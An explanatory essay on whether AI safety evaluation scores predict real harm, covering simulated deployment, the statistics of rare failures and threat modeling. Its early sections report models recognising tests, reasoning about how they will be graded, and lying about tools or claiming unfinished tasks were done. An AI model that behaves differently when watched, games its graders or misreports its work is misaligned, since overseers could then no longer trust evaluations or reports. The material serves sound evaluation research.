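Simulation has a clearer advantage over conventional tests in avoiding evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Separate runs of GPT-5.2 judged whether transcripts of the same model's work came from tests or real use. They labeled 98.9 to 100 percent of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, often because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. They gave the same label to 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones.

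A model that can identify a test when asked may not otherwise reason about being tested, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before replying. The model wrote that it was being tested in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of samples from conventional tests for scheming and cheating, depending on the group of tests, and in 0.018 percent of real conversations. Reasoning about how someone would grade or oversee it, which the researchers call metagaming, appeared in 62 to 76 percent of the test samples and 0.12 percent of real conversations. The simulated rates were all within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.

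Six models did worse on a test of whether they respected warnings than they did in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared the test results with comparable situations in logs from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The usual worry is the opposite, that models behave better when they know they are being watched.

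The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed they were being tested. Those that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61 percent of the time. Those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the text succeeded only 23 percent of the time, perhaps because they mistook the warnings for part of the trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only approximately match test cases to real ones.

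OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better scores on this test still tended to do better in use. The scores were therefore useful for comparing the models' safety, but inaccurate as estimates of how safe each one was.

### Agents and public conversations

Simulation is harder when the model is an agent that edits files or searches the web, because a new model may take actions whose results aren't in the old conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model imitate the tools, and tried this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees.

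At first, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and other aids. Rates of misbehavior in simulated GPT-5.4 sessions were also close to those in real ones. That comparison used the same model that had produced the original sessions, so it shows that the simulation is realistic but not that it can predict a new model's behavior. OpenAI has since warned that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can reveal to a model that it is in a simulation.

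People outside OpenAI can't repeat any of this, because the conversations are private. The nearest public substitute is WildChat, the source of Yu and colleagues' prevalence figures. Its conversations date from 2023 and 2024, when people used chatbots differently. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts were off by an average factor of 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data and 2.44 with WildChat. Forecasts based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models was better on a given fault 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

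*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the check to five OpenAI models and 19 faults. The correlation between WildChat rates and real rates was 0.65, and 95 percent of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, so a prediction of 10 cases per 100,000 replies could easily mean a real rate of 1 or 100. The predicted ranking of the models on each fault matched the real ranking moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.57.

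Errors were about 37 times larger for the six faults most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools or about having finished a task, than for the others. WildChat contains little work by agents. Two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3 percent consisted of a single greeting. The real rates came from ChatGPT, where agents do less than in Codex, so a public forecast for a coding agent might be worse still.

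Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either, which makes it harder to identify faults that depend on what the model intended. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error on misconduct rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error on concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. An outside auditor with WildChat could probably tell that one chatbot produces hateful replies more often than another, but would learn much less about whether an agent lies about its work.

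### From a graded reply to an injury

Even an accurate forecast of this kind still only predicts how a grading model will label future replies. The same grader labels both the simulated and the real replies, so its mistakes can affect both sets of labels and cancel out when they are compared.

The grader in the earlier contamination example, which gives better scores to replies with a helpline, would cause this problem. If a new model gave as many unsafe replies as the old one but added a helpline to most of them, the grader's pre-release scores would wrongly predict a fall in unsafe replies, and its post-release scores would appear to confirm it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, points out more generally that a benchmark can produce consistent scores while covering too little of what it is meant to measure.

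Williams and colleagues reply that they used graders already validated for OpenAI's system cards, and they accept that these may be imperfect. Sheahan and Carroll tested whether an OpenAI grader might favor OpenAI models by ranking 15 models from four companies with a second grader. The ranking barely changed, but the second grader was also an OpenAI model, so the two could share a bias. In a stronger check, clinicians would label a sample of the self-harm replies from simulated and real conversations without knowing which were which.

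False alarms matter here, as they do when a classifier searches logs for rare conversations. If 2 in every 100,000 replies were wrongly flagged, they would account for more than half of GPT-5.4's self-harm rate of 3.7 per 100,000.

Even a correct label describes the reply, not what happened to the person who read it. Suppose safety training halves the number of unsafe replies by removing mild ones, but the remaining ones are three times as likely to lead to an injury as the average unsafe reply was before. Injuries would rise by half while the score improved. Injuries could also fall, if training removed the worst replies and left many trivial ones. Nothing in the logs would distinguish the two cases, because both produce a lower rate of unsafe replies.

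The method is least suited to harms that develop slowly. The simulation forecast that 10.6 replies per 100,000 would encourage users to depend on the model emotionally, one of the 20 faults, but the real rate was 32.1. The grader judges only the last reply in each sampled conversation, whereas dependence may build up over months of replies that each look harmless. Williams and colleagues say that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts in early trials. But those trials measured success by graded replies, so they don't show whether longer simulations would better predict harm to users.

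The developer also decides which conversations to include. The study left out users who do not let OpenAI train on their data, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and Temporary Chats, which people might well choose when talking about suicide. The researchers say their rates best describe the remaining conversations. They offer WildChat as a partial answer to the problem of private data and encourage other developers to test public datasets against their own logs.

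Forecasts are also harder to check when the developer acts on them. OpenAI has already used the simulations to guide fixes and release decisions. If a forecast of frequent bad behavior leads the company to repair a model, the real rate will be lower than predicted and the forecast will look wrong. If it leads the company to cancel the release, there will be no real rate to compare. Neither outcome would mean that the simulation had failed. A fair comparison would need a record of the forecasts for every candidate model and of what the company changed afterwards.

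### Whether refusal is one thing

Williams and colleagues forecast each fault separately. When GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.1, the rate of hateful replies fell by half while the rate of disallowed sexual content rose by two-thirds, so no single safety score could have predicted both changes. Yet public leaderboards often average scores across many kinds of harm, on the assumption that a model's willingness to refuse harmful requests is one general trait.

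*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* tested that assumption with the responses of 81 models in HELM Safety. Four HELM Safety datasets plausibly measure refusal, but on three of them models passed 92 to 94 percent of items on average, which left too little variation to analyze. The paper therefore used the fourth, HarmBench, which had a pass rate of 67 percent. Its 398 usable items consist of 199 direct harmful requests, 99 requests set in a longer scenario, and 100 requests for copyrighted text.

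The audit used item response theory, a standard method for analyzing exams. In its simplest form here, the probability that a model passes an item is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's tendency to refuse, b is the difficulty of the item, and a is how sharply the item separates models with different tendencies. If refusal is a single trait, one value of θ for each model should be enough to predict its responses. The researchers fitted the formula to 80 percent of the responses and predicted the rest.

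With one θ per model, the formula gave the actual responses a typical probability of 63 percent (a geometric mean, converted from the published log-loss). With three θs per model, one for each kind of item, this rose to 77 percent. A more flexible version with a single θ reached 72 percent, but it did worse than the version with three θs in all five random splits of the data.

The copyright items seem to explain most of the difference. Whether a model reproduces a protected text depends largely on whether it memorized the text in training, which has little to do with recognizing danger. Without the copyright items, one θ gave a probability of 75 percent and two gave 76 percent. The second θ helped in every split, so the direct and scenario items may still differ, but a single score for both would lose little predictive accuracy.

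Averaging can also distort comparisons between companies. Among models with similar overall scores, those from OpenAI and Anthropic differed on 13 items. When the researchers matched models within each kind of item instead, only one difference remained. They caution that this matching could also hide real differences between the companies, and the pool had only 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic. Two language models produced the item scores, so the audit applies to HELM's version of HarmBench and might come out differently with the original scoring.

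The audit contains no outcome data, but it is relevant to prediction because a blended score has no clear outcome to predict. A study could compare scores on the 100 copyright items with takedown notices, but the weapons items would need a different outcome measure. If the average of the two sets of scores failed to predict either outcome, it would be unclear whether the items or the averaging caused the failure.

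### Evidence from outside OpenAI

Other developers have published advice about tests more often than checks of whether test results predicted behavior. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 13, 2026) draws on the company's own experience to recommend that a safety test measure whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. In practice, the company reduces this to whether the model "did the right thing" with a given input. Someone would still have to establish that responses judged right lead to less harm.

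Several of the recommendations address weaknesses that would make such a check unreliable. Ryan reports, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, that Anthropic considers refusing to engage with a user in crisis a failure, even though a refusal test would reward it. According to Business Standard, Anthropic thinks grading models may overlook harmful information or favor longer answers and models from their own developer. A grader may also pass a harmful reply because the reply includes a warning, much as in the helpline example. Anthropic recommends comparing automated graders with human experts.

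Anthropic also recommends simulating conversations of several turns, and it fails the model if any reply is inappropriate. OpenAI's simulation counts single replies, so the companies' figures are not comparable. In a hypothetical case where each reply independently had a 1 percent chance of being unsafe, a model would fail about 18 percent of 20-reply conversations (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18). Both ways of counting are valid, but for self-harm the per-conversation figure is probably more useful, because it measures the risk to a user who has a long conversation.

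Academic researchers have rarely had outcomes to compare scores with. Wang and colleagues tested whether agent-safety benchmarks predicted results they had held out of their main analysis. They rank this as their weakest evidence because they had only enough data to detect large effects, and because the outcomes were also test results.

People who build the benchmarks share some of these doubts. In interviews for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), one developer of safety benchmarks said it was generally unclear what a good or bad score meant, beyond letting a company say its product was okay. Another worried that the scores could give developers a false sense of safety.

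A non-exhaustive search found no independent studies comparing safety benchmark scores with recorded incidents or complaints. None of the studies described here compares scores with realized harm. The closest is OpenAI's comparison of graded replies before and after release, which covers one company's chatbot and a series of models that behaved similarly.

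## Why the absence of catastrophes does not confirm a score

Developers have released many AI systems that they scored as acceptably safe, and none is known to have caused a catastrophe. It is tempting to count this as a success for the scores. The argument has three premises:

1. Developers scored the systems they released as safe.
2. No catastrophe followed.
3. If the scores had been wrong, a catastrophe would probably have followed.

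The argument that the absence of catastrophes shows the scores were right assumes that a dangerous system would probably have caused one by now. People usually leave this premise unstated, and it is the weakest in the argument. Catastrophes may be so rare that even a dangerous system would probably go years without causing one, and safeguards may have prevented one that was otherwise likely. Human extinction raises a separate problem with the premise that no catastrophe has occurred, because nobody would be alive to find it false.

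### The rule of three

Suppose a tester runs n independent trials, each with the same probability p of a failure. The chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent, since any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time. Setting the two equal gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

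When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026) applies it to red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful replies, in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If a model gives no harmful reply to 520 prompts, the number in the widely used benchmark AdvBench, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57 percent, or one in 174.

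For catastrophes, the natural trial is a year. Three years without a catastrophe are too few for the approximation, but the exact formula gives a 95 percent upper confidence bound of 63 percent on the annual probability of one. At that confidence level, the three years do not rule out a better-than-even chance of a catastrophe each year.

Counting the billions of conversations in those three years, rather than the years themselves, doesn't make the record any more reassuring. If n is the number of conversations, the bound of 3/n per conversation is tiny. But with another n conversations over the next three years, that bound still allows up to three expected catastrophes, or one a year.

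### How much a clean result changes the odds

An upper bound shows which failure rates a clean result makes implausible. It does not show how much the result should change anyone's opinion about whether a system is dangerous. For that, we can compare how likely the clean result would be in each case. If p₁ is the harm rate of a dangerous system and p₀ the rate of a safe one, the likelihood ratio is

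[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

The new odds that the system is dangerous equal the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 cuts them to a tenth.

Kaur's main example is a test in which a model gives no harmful replies to 520 prompts. The example assumes that a dangerous model would reply harmfully to 1 prompt in 1,000 and a safe one to 1 in 2,000. A dangerous model is then (0.999/0.9995)⁵²⁰, or about 0.77, times as likely as a safe one to produce this result. A person who thought the model equally likely to be dangerous or safe should therefore lower their estimate of the chance of danger from 50 to 44 percent.

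A few years without a catastrophe are very weak evidence that a system is safe. Suppose a dangerous system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a safe one has a 1 in 100,000 chance. After three years without a catastrophe, the likelihood ratio is (0.999/0.99999)³, or about 0.997, so someone who initially put the probability that the system is dangerous at 50 percent would lower it to 49.9. Halving the odds that it is dangerous would take about 700 years without a catastrophe. A single catastrophe would multiply those odds by about 100.

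Years without a catastrophe are some evidence against very high estimates of risk. If a "dangerous" score meant a 20 percent chance of catastrophe each year, three years without one would roughly halve the odds that the score was correct. But those three years would be almost no evidence against an annual risk of 1 in 1,000, which most people would still consider far too high for an event that could kill thousands.

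### Where testing runs out

Kaur uses the same formula to work out which claims a benchmark could ever support. The table shows how many prompts a model would have to answer, all harmlessly, to shift the odds by a given amount, assuming a safe model fails half as often as a dangerous one.

| Harm rate of a dangerous model | Prompts to halve the odds of danger | Prompts to cut them a hundredfold |
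|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 921,028 |

The hundredfold standard would suit a regulator who starts from even odds that a model is dangerous and thinks releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 items, which is enough to meet both standards if the harm rate is 1 in 100 but neither if it is 1 in 10,000.

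The most that a single result can shift belief under a fixed testing budget is what Kaur calls a test's evidential ceiling. Rescoring or averaging the same results can't raise it. If t is the likelihood ratio the tester wants, N the largest feasible number of trials and r the safe model's harm rate as a fraction of the dangerous one's, then the lowest harm rate at which a clean result is good enough is approximately

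−ln t / (N(1 − r))

With 100,000 trials, r = 1/2 and the modest aim of halving the odds, this boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000. Below it, no feasible benchmark of this kind can certify a model as safe. Kaur does not claim that any particular weapons category falls below the boundary, because the real rates are contested and mostly unmeasured.

The boundary depends on the choice of 100,000 trials. A developer with automated graders might run ten times as many, which would lower the boundary tenfold. The assumption about the safe model matters less, because the boundary would fall only by half even if that model never failed.

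Above the boundary, benchmarks are more informative than their critics suggest. If a dangerous model responds harmfully to 1 in 100 prompts, a test of 520 prompts with no harmful replies cuts the odds of danger to about a fourteenth of their earlier value. By Kaur's formula, even one harmful reply would favor safety and cut the odds to about a seventh, because a dangerous model would give about five on average.

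These results assume that the trials are approximately independent, but real prompts often aren't. Test writers may produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. If prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation, but clustering always makes a clean result less informative.

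The prompts must also resemble those the model will receive in use. Kaur found that prompts in two popular benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to ordinary users' queries. The benchmark prompts might still resemble real attackers' requests, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of such requests to compare them with.

A failure that is too rare to show up in testing can still occur many times in a large deployment. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance that a test of 1 million conversations will contain it is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10 percent. Over a billion conversations, users would encounter it about 100 times. OpenAI's replay of old conversations would probably miss it too, because Williams and colleagues set their detection threshold for new misbehavior at about 0.003 percent, which is 300 times the rate of this failure.

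### The million-year test

Aircraft software engineers ran into this limit decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be one in a billion. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing, so waiting for one failure would take about 1.14 million years with a single copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

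Butler and Finelli also asked whether fixing bugs could shorten the wait. They fitted a trend to the falling failure rate in an experiment where programmers removed bugs one at a time, then extended the trend to the required level. For one program, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. This estimate generously assumes that the trend continues far beyond the data.

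Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that testing gets slower because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it helps less. In one command and control system, total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the average time between failures at that point, and the ratio rose to 70 after 130 failures. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and they see no apparent way to gain confidence in it except to run the software for a long time without trouble.

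This last point is a problem for AI because developers replace their models every few months, and a new model differs from the old one by much more than a bug fix. The likelihood ratio assumes that the risk stays the same, so years without a catastrophe under earlier models are even weaker evidence about the current one than the ratio indicates.

Software that engineers can test much faster than it runs in normal use is an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives one input a month and handles it in a tenth of a second, the million-year test would take only 16 days. Language models can also be tested faster to some extent, because a developer can generate millions of replies in parallel. But a weapons attack also needs an attacker, materials and months of work, which testers can't reproduce a million times.

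Measurement can still be useful at lower standards of reliability. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), an overview of research sponsored by the UK Ministry of Defence, concludes that the methods don't suit all software, but that not using them where they are suitable may mean missing chances to reduce risk.

### Getting more from each test

Researchers mainly address the problem of rare failures by making each trial more discriminating, producing failures on purpose, or extrapolating from behavior that comes close to failure.

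Kaur suggests using a test that separates dangerous models from safe ones more sharply. In Kaur's illustrative example, a skilled red team can extract harmful help from 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones. If the team fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. To get as much evidence from an ordinary benchmark with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, a tester would need about 4,400 prompts. But if the team also succeeds with 85 percent of safe models, a failure gives a ratio of only 0.67, so a high success rate against dangerous models is not enough to make a good test.

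To find the 90 percent figure, the team has to try its methods on a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed with them. The team must also count a whole campaign as one trial, even one of a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the replies to earlier ones.

Another approach is to oversample dangerous cases and correct for it afterwards. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful replies more often. They collect replies from the unsafe version and weight each one by

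probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

Suppose, for illustration, that every harmful reply is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version as from the original model, and that 100 of the unsafe version's 1,000 replies are harmful. Each counts as one thousandth of a harmful reply, so the original model's estimated rate is 0.1 in 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no unsafe version and instead samples more from half-written replies that seem to be heading toward a failure.

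In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search for rare behavior in stages. They find the prompts that produced the most severe replies, search near them for prompts that produce worse replies, and repeat. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, behavior that appears after four stages has a probability of about 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. So far they have tried this on overlong and repetitive replies. They warn against treating the results as estimates of how often such behavior occurs in deployment, because the prompts come from an artificial distribution.

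A gain of 10 or 20 times is useful, but it would not make a million-year test practical. Oversampling is also risky. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) note in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test. An agent that attacks other computers might hurt people, while a harmful reply that stays in a laboratory file probably hurts nobody.

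Extrapolation avoids this by using cases in which the model has not failed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability p that a given query will produce a harmful output, even if the model has never produced one in response to it. They convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and look at the ten queries with the highest scores. They then fit the line

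ln(1/n) = aψ + b

where n means that one query in n scores at least ψ. Extending the line gives a forecast for the riskiest query in a much larger deployment.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one in a million chance of producing the output (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, and if the straight-line trend holds, it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would then have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60. The tester would have good reason to expect failures despite having seen none.

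Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. The deployments in their experiments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, and they did not study what happens if users start asking different things.

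Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. The method works only if the fitted line stays straight far beyond the data and the test includes the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. If the test lacks a rare kind of input, fitting the line better will not help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model itself so that its worst failures become easier to predict. In a password game and a simple simulated maze with traps, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60.

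For a weapons score, the missing input may be the expert attacker whose questions nobody thought to include.

### When a warning prevents the harm

The absence of a catastrophe also does not show that a high risk score was a false alarm. As with OpenAI's forecasts of misbehavior, the developer may have acted on the score. No catastrophe would occur if the warning was false, or if it was correct and led to effective safeguards.

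The sociologist Robert Merton, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), called this problem a "suicidal prophecy", meaning a prediction that changes people's behavior so much that it fails to come true. A well-known medical example appears in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015), where pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients because doctors knew they were at high risk and gave them intensive care. A hospital that judged risk by death rates alone might have sent these patients home.

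*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) formalizes the problem. Machine learning normally assumes that outcomes come from a fixed distribution D, regardless of the predictor θ. The paper replaces D with D(θ), the distribution that results once people act on the predictions. A predictor can fit D(θ) well and still be badly wrong about what would have happened if nobody had acted. So outcomes recorded with safeguards in place can't directly test whether a catastrophic-risk score is right about the risk without them.

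Suppose a dangerous system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and safeguards prevent 99 percent of catastrophes. Its annual risk falls to 1 in 100,000, the same as that of the safe system without safeguards in the earlier calculation. The likelihood ratio between the two is then exactly 1, however long the period without a catastrophe lasts.

Years without a catastrophe could still be evidence that the system and its safeguards are safe together, which may be all a regulator needs to know. But it would be a mistake to remove the safeguards because nothing had happened. The absence of catastrophes doesn't confirm a low risk score either, because people outside the developer also prevent harm. If companies that make DNA refuse suspicious orders and the police catch plotters, their work may be why a model wrongly scored as safe has caused no catastrophe.

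To tell a correct warning from a false alarm, investigators need to know what happens without the safeguards.

| | With effective safeguards | Without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warning | Few or no catastrophes | Catastrophes at about the predicted rate |
| False alarm | Few or no catastrophes | Few or no catastrophes |

The most reliable comparison would be an experiment that randomly assigns safeguards to systems with the same risk score. For present harms, a developer could approximate this by giving a new self-harm safeguard to randomly chosen users first and comparing injuries between them and other users before releasing it to everyone. This raises ethical questions, but gradual releases are common in software. Investigators could also compare systems that score just above and just below the threshold that triggers safeguards, since their underlying risks should be similar.

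Running systems without safeguards to see whether they cause catastrophes would be unethical, and it would take too long. By the rule of three, if the yearly risk without safeguards is 1 in 1,000, investigators would need to observe about 3,000 system-years for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one catastrophe. Comparing systems just above and just below a threshold would also fail, because both groups would almost certainly have no catastrophes.

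A more practical check is to examine what the safeguards blocked. In a secure laboratory, investigators could give the blocked requests to a copy of the model without safeguards and ask experts whether its replies would have helped a real attacker. If the requests were serious and the replies useful, that would support the warning, although investigators would still have to assume how many such attempts would have ended in deaths. A lack of serious requests would be harder to interpret, because attackers who know about the safeguards may not try.

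### When nobody is left to keep the record

Human extinction raises a different difficulty, which Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) describe in *Anthropic Shadow*. ("Anthropic" here refers to the conditions that observers need in order to exist, not the company.) They were writing about asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and similar natural events, whose frequency scientists estimate from the past. They argue that people can only look back on a past that they survived. A catastrophe that kills everyone leaves nobody to study it, so the records people have make such catastrophes look rarer than they are.

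In their simplest model, a catastrophe happens with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. Among the histories in which people survive, the share that contain a past catastrophe is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If a catastrophe has a probability P of 0.5 and people would survive it with a probability Q of 0.1, then it has happened in 0.05/0.55, or about 9 percent, of the cases where people survive. Survivors who took that share for the true probability would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If nobody could survive the catastrophe, Q and the share would both be zero, however large P was. On this reasoning, the fact that AI has not caused human extinction is no evidence that the risk is low.

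In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes the claimed bias. The disagreement can be illustrated with 2,000 imaginary worlds, half with a yearly extinction risk of 10 percent and half with no risk. After ten years, about 349 of the risky worlds and all 1,000 safe ones still have people in them. All the survivors have the same record of no extinctions, but far more of them live in safe worlds, so a survivor who doesn't know which kind of world they live in has reason to think it is safe. The likelihood ratio is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, just as it would be for any other clean record.

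Critics of the survivorship argument can also appeal to a thought experiment from the philosopher John Leslie, in which a prisoner faces a firing squad of expert marksmen and they all miss. The prisoner could never have observed being killed, but surviving still seems to be a reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. The dispute is about whether people may treat their own survival as evidence or must assume it before weighing other evidence. I think the critics are right, because a low risk makes survival more likely.

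For AI, whether survival counts as evidence about extinction risk currently makes almost no difference if the yearly risk is small. Suppose we compare a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 with one of 1 in 100,000. After three years without extinction, the likelihood ratio of the higher risk to the lower is 0.997 if survival counts as evidence and exactly 1 if it doesn't. This difference would matter only with a much longer record or a much higher risk.

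Survivorship bias also doesn't affect most of the events that catastrophic-risk scores cover. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Even an attack that killed a million people would leave billions to record it, so the absence of such attacks is evidence about the risk, however weak.

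## Threat models and the parts of them that can be tested

A few years without a catastrophe are very weak evidence about catastrophic risk, so a score for that risk must rest mainly on an argument about how a catastrophe would happen. Safety researchers call this argument a threat model, and it describes a causal path from an AI system's properties, through people and events, to a specified harm. Because it makes causal claims, people can find some of its mistakes before anyone is hurt.

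The table breaks down a simple, invented threat model for a biological attack planned with a chatbot's help.

| Part | Claim | Evidence that could count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A trained biologist works alone | Records showing that past attackers mostly worked in groups |
| Intent | The biologist wants to kill many people | Court records of people who planned such attacks |
| Capability | The chatbot supplies knowledge the biologist lacks | A trial in which people with the chatbot do no better than people without it |
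| Steps | The attacker must obtain materials, make the weapon and release it | A route that skips one of these steps |
| Defenses | Suppliers refuse suspicious orders | Test orders that suppliers fill |
| Size of harm | Hundreds of people die | Records of past outbreaks and releases |

Some of these claims are much easier to check than others. Researchers can test the capability claim by recruiting people for a trial. But very few people have ever attempted such an attack, so evidence about intent is thin and may not apply to the next attacker.

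We can't infer the risk of catastrophe from a test result without a path like this connecting the two. Suppose a model refuses 97 percent of weapons requests and answers the other 3 percent, and an attacker needs only one answer. An attacker who can rephrase the request 100 times, with independent results, has a 95 percent chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). If the developer bans the account after three tries, the chance is 9 percent. The model's score is the same in both cases, and only the claim about defenses differs. Neither percentage matters much if the attacker's main difficulty is making the weapon.

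*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks in themselves. The paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and governance.

AI companies publish little of the reasoning behind their threat models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the catastrophic-risk policies of 12 AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for stating how much risk the company will accept and explaining why its thresholds and safeguards keep the risk below that level was 17 percent. Companies may have done more work than they published, but outsiders can't check unpublished threat models.

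### From a path to a number

A quantitative risk model attaches numbers to a threat model. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a procedure with six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. For cyberattacks this gave 560 combinations, and the researchers kept a small number that were plausible and, for the most part, already common.
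2. Break each scenario into quantities that someone could estimate.
3. Estimate those quantities for attackers without AI, mainly from historical records. This is the baseline.
4. Choose tests, usually benchmarks, that are relevant to each quantity.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system that could complete a given benchmark task.
6. Combine the estimates.

For deliberate attacks, the combination is a product:

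expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × harm per success

An attack succeeds only if all its steps do, so

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

When a threat model multiplies the probabilities of successive steps, each one must be the probability of success given success at the earlier steps. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each of two steps 90 percent of the time, while the other half succeed at each step 10 percent of the time. Half of all attackers pass the first step, and half would pass the second if everyone tried it. Multiplying these two rates gives 25 percent. But 90 percent of those who pass the first step are skilled, so 82 percent of them pass the second, and the probability of passing both is 41 percent.

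Experts also give a range for each quantity. A computer draws one value from each range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this thousands of times. The result is a distribution of possible totals, which allows claims such as "there is a 10 percent chance that yearly damage exceeds a billion dollars".

### A ransomware model

The same research group applied the procedure to nine kinds of cyberattack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents one of them in full. In it, criminal groups of about ten people break into small and medium-sized companies, steal data, encrypt the companies' files and demand a ransom.

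The baseline assumes ten such groups, each making 200 attempts a year, and a 6.4 percent chance that any given attempt succeeds. That gives 128 successful attacks a year. Each costs the victim about $0.8 million, for an annual total of about $102 million.

The 6.4 percent is the product of the probabilities of each step in the attack. The researchers give attackers a 65 percent chance of spreading through the company's network, 90 percent of collecting the data, 90 percent of staying in contact with their software and 80 percent of completing the encryption, so the remaining steps, such as breaking in and gaining administrator rights, must have a combined probability of about 15 percent.

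Most of the damage is the cost of recovery, with a best estimate of $650,000 and a range of $300,000 to $1.5 million. The expected ransom is $165,000, with a range of $50,000 to $400,000, because the researchers assume that 30 percent of victims pay an average of $550,000. If nothing else changes, the yearly total falls to $45 million when both costs are at the bottom of their ranges and rises to $243 million when both are at the top.

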